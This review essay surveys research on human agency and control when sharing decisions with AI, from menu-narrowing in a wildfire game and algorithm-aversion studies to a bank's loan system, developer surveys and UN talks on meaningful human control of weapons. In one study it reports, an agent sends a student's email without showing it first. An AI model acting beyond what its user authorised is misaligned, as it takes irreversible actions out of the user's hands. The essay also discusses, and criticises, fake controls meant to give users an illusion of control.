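Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, recruited 1,600 people through Prolific to play ten rounds each of a wildfire game. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, each healthy, burning or burnt. Every turn, the player picks one burning tile to douse, which leaves it burnt. The tiles still burning may then set fire to their healthy neighbours, and tiles with more trees catch fire more easily. An undoused fire burns out after three turns. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

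The software fades out some of the burning tiles, and the player can't select those. It relies on an AI agent that the researchers trained on 150,000 simulated games. The agent scores every burning tile by how well the game is likely to go if someone douses it. The software rescales the scores so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It always keeps the best tile, and keeps any other tile *a* if

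s(a) + W ≥ 1 − ε

Here s(a) is the tile's rescaled score, and ε is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how far below the best a tile may fall. W is a small random bonus, averaging about 0.008, that the software redraws each turn and adds to every tile except the best.

Suppose five tiles are burning, with scores of 1, 0.95, 0.88, 0.60 and 0, and ε is 0.1. To be available, a tile needs a score of at least 0.9, including the bonus. The top two qualify. The third needs a bonus of at least 0.02, which it gets about one time in twenty, so the player usually chooses between two tiles. She would have four tiles if ε were 0.5 and all five if it were 1. If ε were 0, she would have only the best tile and would be carrying out the agent's decision.

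The menu's length therefore changes from turn to turn. If the agent rates one tile far above the rest, the player can choose only that tile, and if it rates six about equally, she can choose any of the six. Straitouri and colleagues call ε the level of human agency, by which they mean the freedom the menu leaves the player, not her sense of agency.

### Tuning the menu

A designer needs to find the value of ε that works best with real people, but testing every value thoroughly would take a huge number of games. The random bonus makes the search easier because it makes a tile's chance of appearing rise gradually with ε. Without it, the tile scoring 0.88 would be missing at ε = 0.119 and present at ε = 0.12, so results could jump between two almost identical settings. Straitouri and colleagues prove that, with the bonus, average results cannot change faster than a certain rate as ε changes,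 so a setting that does very badly is also evidence against nearby settings.

Their search method is a bandit algorithm, one of a family named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). Such algorithms decide which option to try next in order to find the one that pays best. This one has four steps:

1. Split the range from 0 to 1 in half, and have people play a few games at the midpoint of each half (ε = 0.25 and ε = 0.75).
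2. Discard a half if its midpoint did so much worse than the other that the best setting is unlikely to lie there.
3. Split whatever remains in half again and repeat, with more games at each midpoint (4, then 16, then 64 in the researchers' test) and less tolerance for poor results.
4. When the games run out, use the midpoint that did best in the latest round.

The researchers tested the method on results they had already collected from players, and it came closer to the best setting than a search that spread the same number of games evenly over the range. They also proved that the shortfall shrinks as the number of games grows, but this guarantee holds only with a certain probability. For the rate of increase they used in the test (4, 16, 64), their formula gives no useful lower limit on that probability. The test is therefore stronger evidence than the proof for the method working in practice.

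### How much the players added

The best results came with ε at around 0.1. They were 29.65% better than those of people who could choose any burning tile, and 2.31% better than those of the AI agent playing alone. Each tile that catches fire costs a point, so these percentages describe smaller losses. They work out roughly as follows:

| Who decided | Tiles lost, for every 100 lost by people alone |
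|---|---|
| People alone | 100 |
| AI agent alone | 72 |
| People with narrowed menus | 70 |

Most of the improvement came from the agent. Players added the last two tiles by choosing among options that the agent had rated highly. Even this small advantage may be slightly inflated, because Straitouri and colleagues tried about 40 settings and measured the best one's advantage on the same games they used to pick it. But several settings beat the agent, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

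The researchers recorded only the state of the forest, the player's action and the points at each turn, so the study did not measure felt autonomy or responsibility. The best setting may also have left players with a single tile on some turns. In the drone experiment, participants who had one button in every round felt less autonomous, but someone who has a single option only on some turns may feel differently.

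Two differences between the designs could explain why shorter menus helped so much more in the wildfire game than with drones. The shorter drone menus kept the most common mistakes, while the wildfire software removed any tile that its agent rated poorly, even if it looked tempting. A second-best choice also did much less harm in the wildfire game. Every wrong button crashed the drone, but a tile scoring 0.95 is nearly as good as the best one, so even a player who picks at random from a short menu should do fairly well.

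The drone software was also perfect for nine rounds, so participants could match it but not improve on it. The wildfire agent was good but made mistakes that players could correct. Finally, Straitouri and colleagues searched for the best setting, while Faas and colleagues fixed the length of their menus in advance. Neither experiment varied these features separately, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

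### Forecasts that people can only nudge

Software can also propose a number, such as a forecast, and let the person change it within limits. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether this would reduce algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to use an algorithm they know to be imperfect, even when it does better than they do.

In the first experiment, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 American high-school students on a maths test from nine facts about each student. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, and they knew that a statistical model could make the same predictions with an average error of 17.5 percentiles. Most had to commit in advance to using either the model or their own judgment for all 20 students. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each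 forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

The second experiment, run online with 816 people, varied how far participants could adjust the model's forecasts. When they could make no adjustment, 47% chose the model. When they could adjust by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it. These three groups did not differ significantly, but with about 200 people in each, the experiment was too small to rule out that the tightest limit reduced use by about ten points.

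A limit of two percentiles leaves little room to improve the forecast. Someone who always moved it by the full amount in the right direction would reduce the model's average error from 17.5 to 15.5 at best. They would earn the same 20-cent bonus for either error, because the bonus changed only at every fifth percentile. People also used only part of their allowance, moving the forecasts by an average of 5 percentiles when the limit was 10 and 1.3 when it was 2.

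In the third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 people to a method for making ten forecasts and measured their satisfaction with the process. Some had to accept the model's numbers, some could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and some could change them freely. People who could make changes were more satisfied than those who couldn't, and those with a limit were about as satisfied as those without one.

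Participants then learned how accurate they had been and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use it as it was. Having some control seems to have made people more willing to give it up. However, the second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not yet seen their own mistakes.

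Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily greater control. This resembles the drone experiment, where having two actions instead of one accounted for most of the difference in autonomy. However, the forecasting experiments measured satisfaction, confidence and choice of method, not perceived autonomy, and people may want to adjust a forecast only because they expect to correct its errors. The effect is also not specific to machines. In a further experiment, letting people adjust forecasts raised their use of another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, about as much as it raised their use of the algorithm's (46% to 69%).

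### What later experiments found

Other researchers have reproduced the main effect with different tasks. In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021) asked 157 German students to forecast a share price that averaged €100, and let some change the computer's forecast by up to €5. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals, which averaged 190, and let some adjust the model's prediction by up to 50 bikes.

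| Experiment | Chose the algorithm, no changes allowed | Chose it, limited changes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first | 32% | 76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second | 47% | 68–71% |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | 44% | 69% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 51% | 74% |

The effect of being allowed small changes is therefore well supported. The finding that the size of the limit hardly matters is less certain, because each later experiment offered only one limit when people chose whether to use the algorithm. A limit of 50 bikes is also much looser than one of 2 percentiles.

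Both later experiments also tested other ways to get people to choose the computer. Gubaydullina and colleagues let a third group decide how much weight the computer should give to market sentiment, one of four factors in its forecast. In that group 58% chose the computer, not significantly more than the 44% who chose it when they had no influence. The researchers infer that people want the final say over results, but with just over 50 people in each group, the gap between 58% and 69% could also be chance. Bohlen and colleagues showed some participants graphs of how the model worked, which barely changed how many chose it (64%, against 60% without the graphs).

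Being able to change a forecast can make people more confident in it without making them good at finding its mistakes. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, used the student forecasting task but had 292 people choose between an algorithm's predictions and another person's. When participants could not change the predictions, they preferred the algorithm 66% of the time. When they could change them freely, that figure was 7 percentage points higher, and average confidence in the final predictions rose from 41 to 48 out of 100. Yet participants were less likely to adjust predictions with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did, they tended to adjust them by less.

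### Choices that change nothing

Letting forecasters adjust a forecast by at most two percentiles is close to a pseudo-choice, but they can still change the number and they know by how much. Placebo controls, by contrast, are buttons or settings that appear to work but do nothing. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues with buttons that supposedly regulated what people saw on social media. The buttons gave people no real control, but made them feel more in control and trust the system more.

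An option can also work as labelled and still be a pseudo-choice if no sensible person would want it. Gubaydullina and colleagues mention a hotel-booking algorithm whose recommendations people accepted more readily when the list included some less suitable rooms. Similarly, a designer could take a drone operator's menu with one good action and add a manoeuvre that never helps.

Pseudo-choices can raise felt control because people judge their control by what they can observe. An operator sees several options, compares them, presses one and gets a response. She rarely finds out what another option would have done, so she usually can't tell that her choice made no difference. If the outcome is good, she has no reason to investigate and may take some of the credit. The forecasting experiments suggest another reason. People value being able to intervene even when they make little use of it, and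 an operator who rarely uses a control may never notice that it has no effect.

Gubaydullina and colleagues propose studying whether designers could "merely give users the illusion of having control". The argument for such an illusion is that people would accept a better algorithm without being able to make its forecasts worse. In their experiment, participants who relied on the computer earned about €10, and those who relied on themselves earned about €9. If a fake control persuades someone to use the computer, that person may well be better off. But the researchers gave their own participants real influence over the computer's design because they did not want to deceive them.

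Their reluctance was justified. Someone who accepts a system because of a fake dial has agreed to an arrangement that doesn't exist, and might have refused the real one. The illusion can also be dangerous, because an operator who believes her veto works has no reason to demand a real one or look for another way to stop the machine. If something goes wrong, she and her employer may both blame her for an outcome she could not have changed.

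Designers would also gain very little from the deception. Participants in the forecasting experiments knew how far they could change the numbers, because Dietvorst and colleagues made them type out a sentence describing the limit. They were still much more likely to choose the algorithm than participants who couldn't change its forecasts. Accuracy fell only slightly. In the share-price experiment, people who used the computer were off by €13.52 on average when they could adjust its forecasts and €13.40 when they couldn't. Designers can therefore get most of the benefit by offering a small but real choice and being honest about its limits.

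Being honest about the limits of an operator's control doesn't guarantee that other people will blame her fairly. A forecaster who can adjust a prediction by only two percentiles, and signs off on one that turns out to be 30 percentiles wrong, could have corrected very little of the error. If her manager holds her responsible for the whole forecast because she signed it, her small adjustment protects the model's designers from blame much as a fake one would.

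An organisation can check whether an option is a pseudo-choice by comparing results with and without it. In the wildfire experiment, letting people choose from the narrowed menu reduced losses by about 2% compared with leaving everything to the agent. Averages can mislead, because an option such as an emergency stop makes no difference on most days. The comparison therefore has to include the rare failures the option is meant to handle.

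## Which decisions are left to the person: goal, timing or method

The number of available actions doesn't show which parts of a task a person decides. Players in the wildfire game chose which tile to douse, and drone operators chose a manoeuvre, but in both experiments the researchers had already set the goal and when people would act.

Zhang, Sankaran and Aarts (2023), in *A functional analysis of personal autonomy*, divide the pursuit of a goal into three decisions: what to do, when to do it and how. In their model, people's experience of agency depends on how far they can make each decision themselves. They ran three experiments in which another person or an AI agent could take over any of these decisions. Losing any one decision lowered people's experience of agency and, in workplace settings, their motivation. It made almost no difference whether a human or an AI had taken over.

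### Eight ways to divide a decision

Vernhout, Marien and colleagues (2026) tested the same model with institutions, such as employers and governments, in *The impact of restricting ‘what’, ‘when’ and ‘how’ decisions on experienced agency*. They recruited 150 people through Prolific and described five everyday situations: planning a holiday, drawing up a work plan, improving one's health, organising a social event and following Covid-19 safety measures. For each situation, the screen showed whether the participant or an institution would make each of three decisions: what to do, when to do it and how to do it. Every participant rated all eight combinations in all five situations.

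The ratings came from four seven-point questions about freedom of choice, control over the decision, restricted autonomy and responsibility for failing to reach the goal. The researchers averaged the answers into one agency score, so the score mixes feelings of freedom with feelings of responsibility.

The score fell by an average of 1.93 points when an institution decided what to do, 1.61 when it decided how and 1.37 when it decided when. The losses accumulated. The three decisions also interacted, but weakly by comparison, so the overall average of 3.95 and the three losses give a rough estimate for each combination:

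| Decisions the institution makes | Estimated agency score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4 |
| When | 5.0 |
| How | 4.8 |
| What | 4.5 |
| When and how | 3.4 |
| What and when | 3.1 |
| What and how | 2.9 |
| All three | 1.5 |

Choosing the goal matters more than choosing the timing or the method alone, but less than choosing both timing and method. Someone who has to accept a goal but controls the timing and method scores about a point higher than someone who chooses only the goal. These are averages, and timing mattered most for some participants in the first experiment.

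Vernhout and colleagues suggest that freeing one decision can partly make up for restricting another. For example, a local government that makes visitors use public transport could emphasise that they can still choose what to do in the city and when to come. But visitors already made both decisions, so this gives them no new choice. The estimates imply a gain only when a decision passes from the institution to the person.

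The second experiment gives another reason to doubt that reminders of freedom help. The researchers gave 95 Dutch students three of the same situations, and told about half of them that they would be completely free to enjoy the result once they reached the goal. The message made no difference to the average agency score. Losing the "what" even lowered the score slightly more among students who read the message (2.12 points) than among those who didn't (1.95). However, the researchers did not check whether the message made students think about their future freedom. The three losses ranked in the same order as before.

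In both experiments, who made the three decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in agency scores. In the drone experiment, the number of live buttons accounted for far less of the variation in perceived autonomy. The scenarios probably exaggerate the effect of who decides, because every participant rated all eight combinations, each clearly labelled.

A greater limitation is that participants did not lose control of anything or work with a machine. They imagined the first institution that came to mind and rated how they would feel if it made decisions about, for example, a holiday. The AI agent in Zhang and colleagues' research brings the model closer to automated work, but Vernhout and colleagues adapted their scenarios from that research, so it also relied at least partly on described situations. People may not accurately predict how they would feel if software made their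 decisions all day.

### Free to check anything, but unsure what to do

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), twelve people with experience of marking student work, half from computer science and half from psychology, checked marks that an AI had given. Working in groups of three, they had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed the experience and designed paper prototypes of a better interface.

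The researchers distinguish between timing autonomy (when to do the work) and method autonomy (how to do it). Participants had plenty of method autonomy, since they could check any answers in any way they liked. Most started by re-marking everything, realised that this was impossible, and reported feelings such as frustration, boredom and uselessness. They were unsure whether their job was to correct every mark or to find out where the AI went wrong.

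The what-when-how model doesn't cover this problem well, because it describes who sets the goal, and here nobody had made the goal clear. One participant decided to concentrate on students who might fail because of an AI error, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. This fits the idea that choosing a goal matters, but any clear goal might have helped, even one set by a supervisor.

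Some groups deliberately designed interfaces that gave them less control. Two left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark, because it would tempt them to mark every answer themselves. One group separated finding errors from correcting them. Its members valued the freedom to decide when to correct an error, but gave it up to keep their role clear. An operator may therefore prefer fewer actions if the missing ones would draw her into work that isn't hers. The evidence is the stated preference of a handful of people who never used the interfaces they had drawn.

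### A loan decision that nobody could overrule

Outside the laboratory, people who lose the authority to make a decision may look for another way to influence it. In *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021) studied a large bank where an AI system had taken over decisions on loans of up to $100,000. They interviewed 39 loan consultants, 14 of the bank's managers and 11 people at the system's supplier.

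Consultants could change or ignore an earlier tool's recommendations. The new system decides whether to grant a loan and on what terms, and they can't overrule it. The consultant enters the customer's details, receives the decision within minutes and explains it using an automatically generated guide. The system also structures the conversation, so it determines much of how the consultant works as well as the decision.

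Experienced consultants felt that they had lost the core of their profession, and one described the new role as "data entry assistant". Some learned to change the system's decisions by altering what they entered. The system tended to reject people who had only recently moved to Germany, but did not verify how long they had lived there. One consultant explained that changing one year to two could turn a rejection into an approval. The supplier introduced software to detect such patterns, though its former chief executive said that it tolerated some manipulation.

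These consultants had more influence than their official role gave them. They could not overrule the system, so counting overruled decisions would not reveal that influence. Douer and Meyer's measure could miss it too. Anyone who knew what the consultant had typed could predict the decision, so the formula would attribute it to the automation even though a false entry had determined it. The false entries gave the consultants back some power but made the records unreliable.

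Less experienced consultants, by contrast, felt empowered under the same restrictions. Many had moved from the bank's reception or service desk, and the system let them do a job for which they would not previously have qualified. Some also liked being able to show a rejected customer the system's decision and avoid an argument, because they had not made it themselves.

The scenario experiments can't show this difference, because they compare every restriction with full control. Former service staff had never decided on loans, so they compared the new job with a previous one that gave them less responsibility. The two groups may also have seen the goal differently. If a consultant's goal is to judge loans, the system has taken away the "what", whereas if the goal is to guide customers through an application, the loan decision is only one step in the "how".

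The interviews are good evidence of how people made sense of a real change at work, but not of how common each reaction was. Strich and colleagues do not report how many consultants altered entries. The two groups also differed in status and training, as well as in the decisions they had lost.

### What developers say they would hand over

AI agents can carry out tasks of many steps, so a person who uses one has to settle in advance what it may do without asking. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked software developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. They analysed 1,535 responses about particular tasks from 448 developers, and placed each response on a five-level scale:

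1. AI has no part in the task.
2. AI makes suggestions, and the developer does the work.
3. AI produces the work, but it takes effect only after the developer approves it.
4. AI goes ahead by default, and the developer can stop it.
5. AI decides and acts with little or no human involvement.

In 74% of responses, developers accepted level 3 at most. They accepted up to level 4 in 10% and up to level 5 in 16%. The typical limit was level 3 for writing code, testing and running systems, but level 2 for design and for work such as mentoring and communication.

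The step from level 2 to level 3 gives the AI permission to act, and the step from level 3 to level 4 gives it permission to decide. Different factors predicted whether developers allowed each step. Developers who felt one standard deviation more accountable for a task had 18% lower odds of letting AI produce the work. The odds of letting AI proceed without approval were 22% lower when developers identified more with a task and 20% higher when the task was more mentally demanding. Having a choice made drone operators feel more responsible, and the developers' answers suggest that expecting to be held accountable for a result may also make people want to produce it themselves.

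These associations are weak. The measured factors together, including the type of task, explained about 7% of the variation in how much autonomy developers accepted. Consistent differences between individual developers explained much more.

A developer who specifies a feature, lets an agent write the code and approves the result still decides what gets built and whether to accept it, but gives up much of the control over how it is built. The scenario experiments suggest that developers should find this fairly easy to accept, though one did not want AI to write code from a finished design because "I enjoy coding". For people like this, writing the code is the reason for doing the job. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 workers and found that the tasks AI could most plausibly take over may disproportionately be ones that workers associate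 with agency or happiness.

The developers stated preferences about future work. The survey did not measure how much agency they felt while using AI, and they all worked for a company that strongly encourages its use. A developer who insists on approving every change might stop caring after a month of faultless code, or might come to resent approving hundreds of changes a day.

### An email sent without asking

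In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can work with files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated several aspects of it from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve actions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
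| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Identify the right assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students commented on this. Submitting the wrong assignment could have done more harm than a clumsy email, but in that task the agent only named a file, and the student could check it before acting. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone did not explain the reaction. They suspect the students reacted because the email could not be undone and another person would see it, though their design can't separate the two.

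The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent went beyond what the user would have authorised, even if it did the job well. They inferred it from the students' comments rather than measuring it directly. The email also had the lowest success rating by a wide margin, so part of the dissatisfaction may have been with the result. No group used a version of the agent that asked first, so the study doesn't show how much a preview would have helped.

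One student told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited in case the student wanted to add or remove something. Under the what-when-how model, the student chose the goal and lost control mainly over the timing, the decision that mattered least in the scenarios. But sending the email also ended the student's last chance to change its wording, so control over timing may matter much more when it protects control over the other decisions.

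### Letting an assistant watch but not interrupt

An assistant that offers help unasked also takes some control over timing, because it decides when to interrupt. Khan, Ali and Huang (2026, *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*) built one that follows a user's screen, speech and clicks, then either stays silent, asks whether the user wants help, or helps directly. Sixteen people used it while exploring public data on fatal police use of force in the United States. They could then separately set what the assistant could observe and how far it could step in.

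Participants could leave every source of information switched on but require the assistant to ask first or stay silent. A single setting for how "proactive" an assistant should be would not allow this combination. Participants could also inspect the assistant's reasons for staying silent, which helped them see that it was still following but had chosen not to interrupt. These choices are stronger evidence than answers about an imaginary system because people made them with a working one, but they still don't measure perceived autonomy.

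Once they had seen what the assistant used as evidence, some participants changed how they clicked, highlighted and spoke so that it could follow them better. Like the loan consultants, they influenced a system's decisions through what it observed, but they did so openly and without falsifying anything. They may have been unusually willing to let the assistant watch because the sessions took place on a researcher's computer, which showed none of their own files or messages.

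## What meaningful human control requires

The amount of control people want when they share decisions with a machine may not be the amount they need to answer for the result. Diplomats and philosophers have debated this requirement mostly in connection with weapons, where the phrase "meaningful human control" originated.

### From a campaign paper to the Geneva talks

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on the UK's policy on autonomous weapons. That year, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, agreed to hold expert meetings on these weapons in Geneva. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), in 2023 the members gave a group of government experts the more definite task of agreeing on the elements of a possible instrument, without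 deciding in advance whether it would be binding.

The drafts settled on a different phrase. In the version of December 2025, CCW GGE LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), it was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the summer of 2026 the draft also included specific measures. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group's final session, lists them:

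- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether the weapon's use is lawful and ethical
- limits on the scale, duration, area, type of target and number of engagements
- assurances that only a human can change the targets and the mission
- a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

During that session, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". In the new wording, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the debate. Israel welcomed the change because the old wording could suggest that a human must control the weapon throughout its operation. The UK argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs. Greece preferred the old wording but could accept the new one, since the text made clear that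 humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch had urged the group to keep "human" attached to both words.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and its wording is the latest that governments have agreed on. It requires control and human judgment to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the international law of armed conflict. A United Nations transcript from just before the adoption records Turkey's statement that it does not read this as creating a new legal standard or requiring constant direct control. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Austria's later complaint that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

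The report has not yet led to a treaty. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the UN talks in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate one, after Russia blocked formal negotiations. The countries involved will keep talking until 2028.

### Why pressing "approve" was not enough

Article 36 never regarded a human's presence as sufficient. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), written for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argue that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them to, without clearly understanding the situation, has no substantive control. They think the user needs accurate information about the technology, its surroundings and the intended result, and time to act on that information. They also think the weapon must behave predictably and someone must be accountable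 for it.

An operator who can refuse a proposal but can't tell a good one from a bad one adds nothing to the machine's judgment by approving it. Douer and Meyer calculated a similar result for an overseer who makes the final decision when working with a far more capable weapon system.

A token approval could also keep a weapon outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. A draft from July 2024 extended the definition to systems that need only "nominal human input after activation", and Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supported this as a safeguard against interpretations in bad faith. The main sentence of the definition adopted in 2026 has no such wording. As quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), it covers weapons capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating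 the system". On its own, that wording could exclude a weapon that cannot fire until someone presses "approve", however little that person understands. The chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, so it would still include a weapon that can fire unaided but has an approval setting.

In some situations, even a token approval would come too late. Singapore's delegate cited air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully once the system is running. Singapore used this example to argue against a proposal that humans should be able to act on their judgment throughout the operation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the same meeting that humans must control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, for example by limiting where it operates, for how long and against what, but that the law does not necessarily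 require direct control over the weapon. On this view, an operator could exercise most of the control before the weapon is switched on, and an "approve" button at the end might add very little.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed the slogan into a philosophical theory with two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

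Tracking means that the system must "be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". These reasons include people's goals, plans and values, and the system includes the machine and the people and rules around it. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) explains that the system has to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them against each other and act on the result. Tracing means that at least one human involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for it.

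Suppose the wind picks up and the delivery drone's software greys out every action except an immediate landing, because landing gives the drone the best chance of surviving. The software has no data about what is on the ground. If there is a playground below, the software responds to the company's interest in its drone but not to a far weightier reason, the safety of the children. The system fails the tracking condition unless the operator can see the playground and refuse the landing.

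Now suppose that engineers add a camera, and the software blocks landings when the camera detects people below. Tracking improves, although the operator does no more than before. But the camera often misses people at dusk. The engineer who knows this believes that landings are entirely the operator's responsibility. The operator agrees, but nobody has told her about the camera. Tracing fails because neither of them both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it.

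The company could meet the condition by training her or by making the engineer answerable for landings at dusk, but not just by naming her as the responsible person. Kozlovski makes this point about the self-driving Uber that killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018, arguing that arbitrarily declaring the safety driver responsible would not achieve tracing. Whoever has the role needs suitable training and a technically feasible way to carry it out.

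Having many options does not guarantee meaningful human control. Kozlovski discusses an example by Baum and colleagues in which Herbert, a personnel executive, has the final say on hiring. He rejects an applicant on the advice of accredited software, which he has good reason to trust but which is biased against Black women. The software leaves all his options open, but its advice rests on a reason that should have played no part, and Herbert cannot know that he is discriminating.

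Philosophers and engineers disagree about how much tracking demands. In the master's thesis *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, Tiebosch (2024) describes a man without medical training who asks a system for a diagnosis and gets a wrong one. Tiebosch considers tracking satisfied, because the system did what the man asked, and says the failure was in tracing. Under Kozlovski's stricter description, a system that weighed the medical evidence badly could fail tracking as well.

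To make the theory easier to use in design, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful human control*, derived four properties from it:

1. People have explicitly defined the morally significant situations in which the system may operate, and the machine stays within them.
2. The humans and the machine have appropriate and compatible models of the task, of each other and of their surroundings.
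3. People's ability and authority to control the system match the responsibility they bear for it.
4. The machine's actions can be linked to the actions of humans who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The first property would rule out landings at dusk until the camera works. The third is the most relevant when an operator has few actions to choose from. If she has one live button and seven seconds to act, but the company holds her responsible for every crash, she has too little control for her responsibility. The company could correct this by giving her more control or by holding her responsible for less.

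### Control without alternatives

Neither tracking nor tracing depends on how many actions the operator can choose from. Both conditions are adapted from *Responsibility and Control* (1998), in which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise.

Fischer and Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control. In one of their examples, Sally is learning to drive in a car with dual controls. She steers to the right, and the instructor does nothing. If she had tried to go any other way, he would have turned the car to the right himself. Sally lacks regulative control, the power to make the car go one way or another. But she has guidance control, because she steers the car to the right herself, for her own reasons. They think that guidance control is enough for responsibility.

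Guidance control requires that the process producing an action respond to reasons and be the person's own. The process responds to reasons if the person can recognise reasons to act differently and can act on them. It is not the person's own if it is the product of, say, brainwashing. To test the first condition, we can imagine Sally using the same process to decide in other circumstances. If she would have tried to brake for a child in the road, her way of driving responds to reasons, even if the instructor's controls would have overridden the brakes.

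The argument relies on Harry Frankfurt's story about Jones, who acts for his own reasons while Black stands by, ready to make him act if he wavers. Frankfurt used the story to attack the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. He proposed a narrower principle, that people are not responsible if they acted *only because* they could not have done otherwise. This does not excuse Jones, because Black's presence played no part in what he did.

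One reply is that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have shown the sign of wavering that would have prompted Black to intervene. Fischer calls this a "flicker of freedom" and considers it too slight to matter. An involuntary twitch or blush that sets off Black's device could hardly make Jones responsible.

Other critics raise the dilemma about whether anything guarantees Jones's action before he decides. Alfred Mele and David Robb answered with a case in which a process in a man's brain will produce his decision at a set moment unless he makes it himself at that moment. The process guarantees the decision but doesn't cause it if he decides on his own. Critics doubt that this process and the man's own deliberation can stay separate. David Widerker objects instead that it is unreasonable to blame Jones if no one can say what he should have done differently. Defenders of Frankfurt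 reply that people can blame Jones for the reasons he acted on, even if they can't name a better option he had.

### The operator with one live button

If Fischer and Ravizza are right, an operator with only one available action can be responsible for taking it, depending on how she came to do so. If the action is landing a drone, and she read the wind speed, agreed that the drone should land, and would have refused to land it on a motorway, she guided the action. If she presses whichever button the software enables, her way of deciding responds only to the software. Even then, she may be responsible for having fallen into that habit.

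The drone experiment can't distinguish careful operators from careless ones. For nine rounds the only live button was the right one, so both had reason to press it. A better test would occasionally make an obviously dangerous action the only live one and count how many people reject it.

Participants with one action felt less responsible than the others. Despite the apparent conflict with their theory, Fischer and Ravizza would largely agree with these participants, because nobody could have prevented the crash they were rating. In another of Fischer and Ravizza's examples, John sees a child drowning and doesn't bother to swim out, unaware that sharks would have stopped him. He may be to blame for not trying, but they hold that he is not responsible for failing to save the child. If the same applies to the drone operators, the participants with several buttons rated their responsibility too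 high.

The military cadets are a harder case for the theory. The system's recommendation left both actions open to them. As long as they still weighed the risks themselves, they had as much guidance control with the recommendation as without it. Yet they felt less responsible. Either they handed some of the weighing to the system, in which case their feelings reflected a real change, or they underestimated their responsibility, and the experiment cannot show which.

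### Does control have to feel like control?

Tiebosch argues that research on the sense of agency supports the tracking condition, because people's sense of agency depends less on physical control than on whether the result matches their intentions. Tiebosch cites experiments in which assistance reduced people's direct control but improved their performance and strengthened their sense of agency.

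This fits a later refinement of tracking by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who rank reasons by how close they are to the action. Wanting to lock a door is a proximal reason, and not wanting burglars in the house is a distal one. They suggest that a system should follow a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one. On this view, a self-driving car that overrides a driver steering towards a collision preserves human control, because the driver also wants to arrive alive. Tiebosch cites work by Wen and colleagues in which a system overrode people's immediate intentions to serve their broader goal, without weakening their sense of agency.

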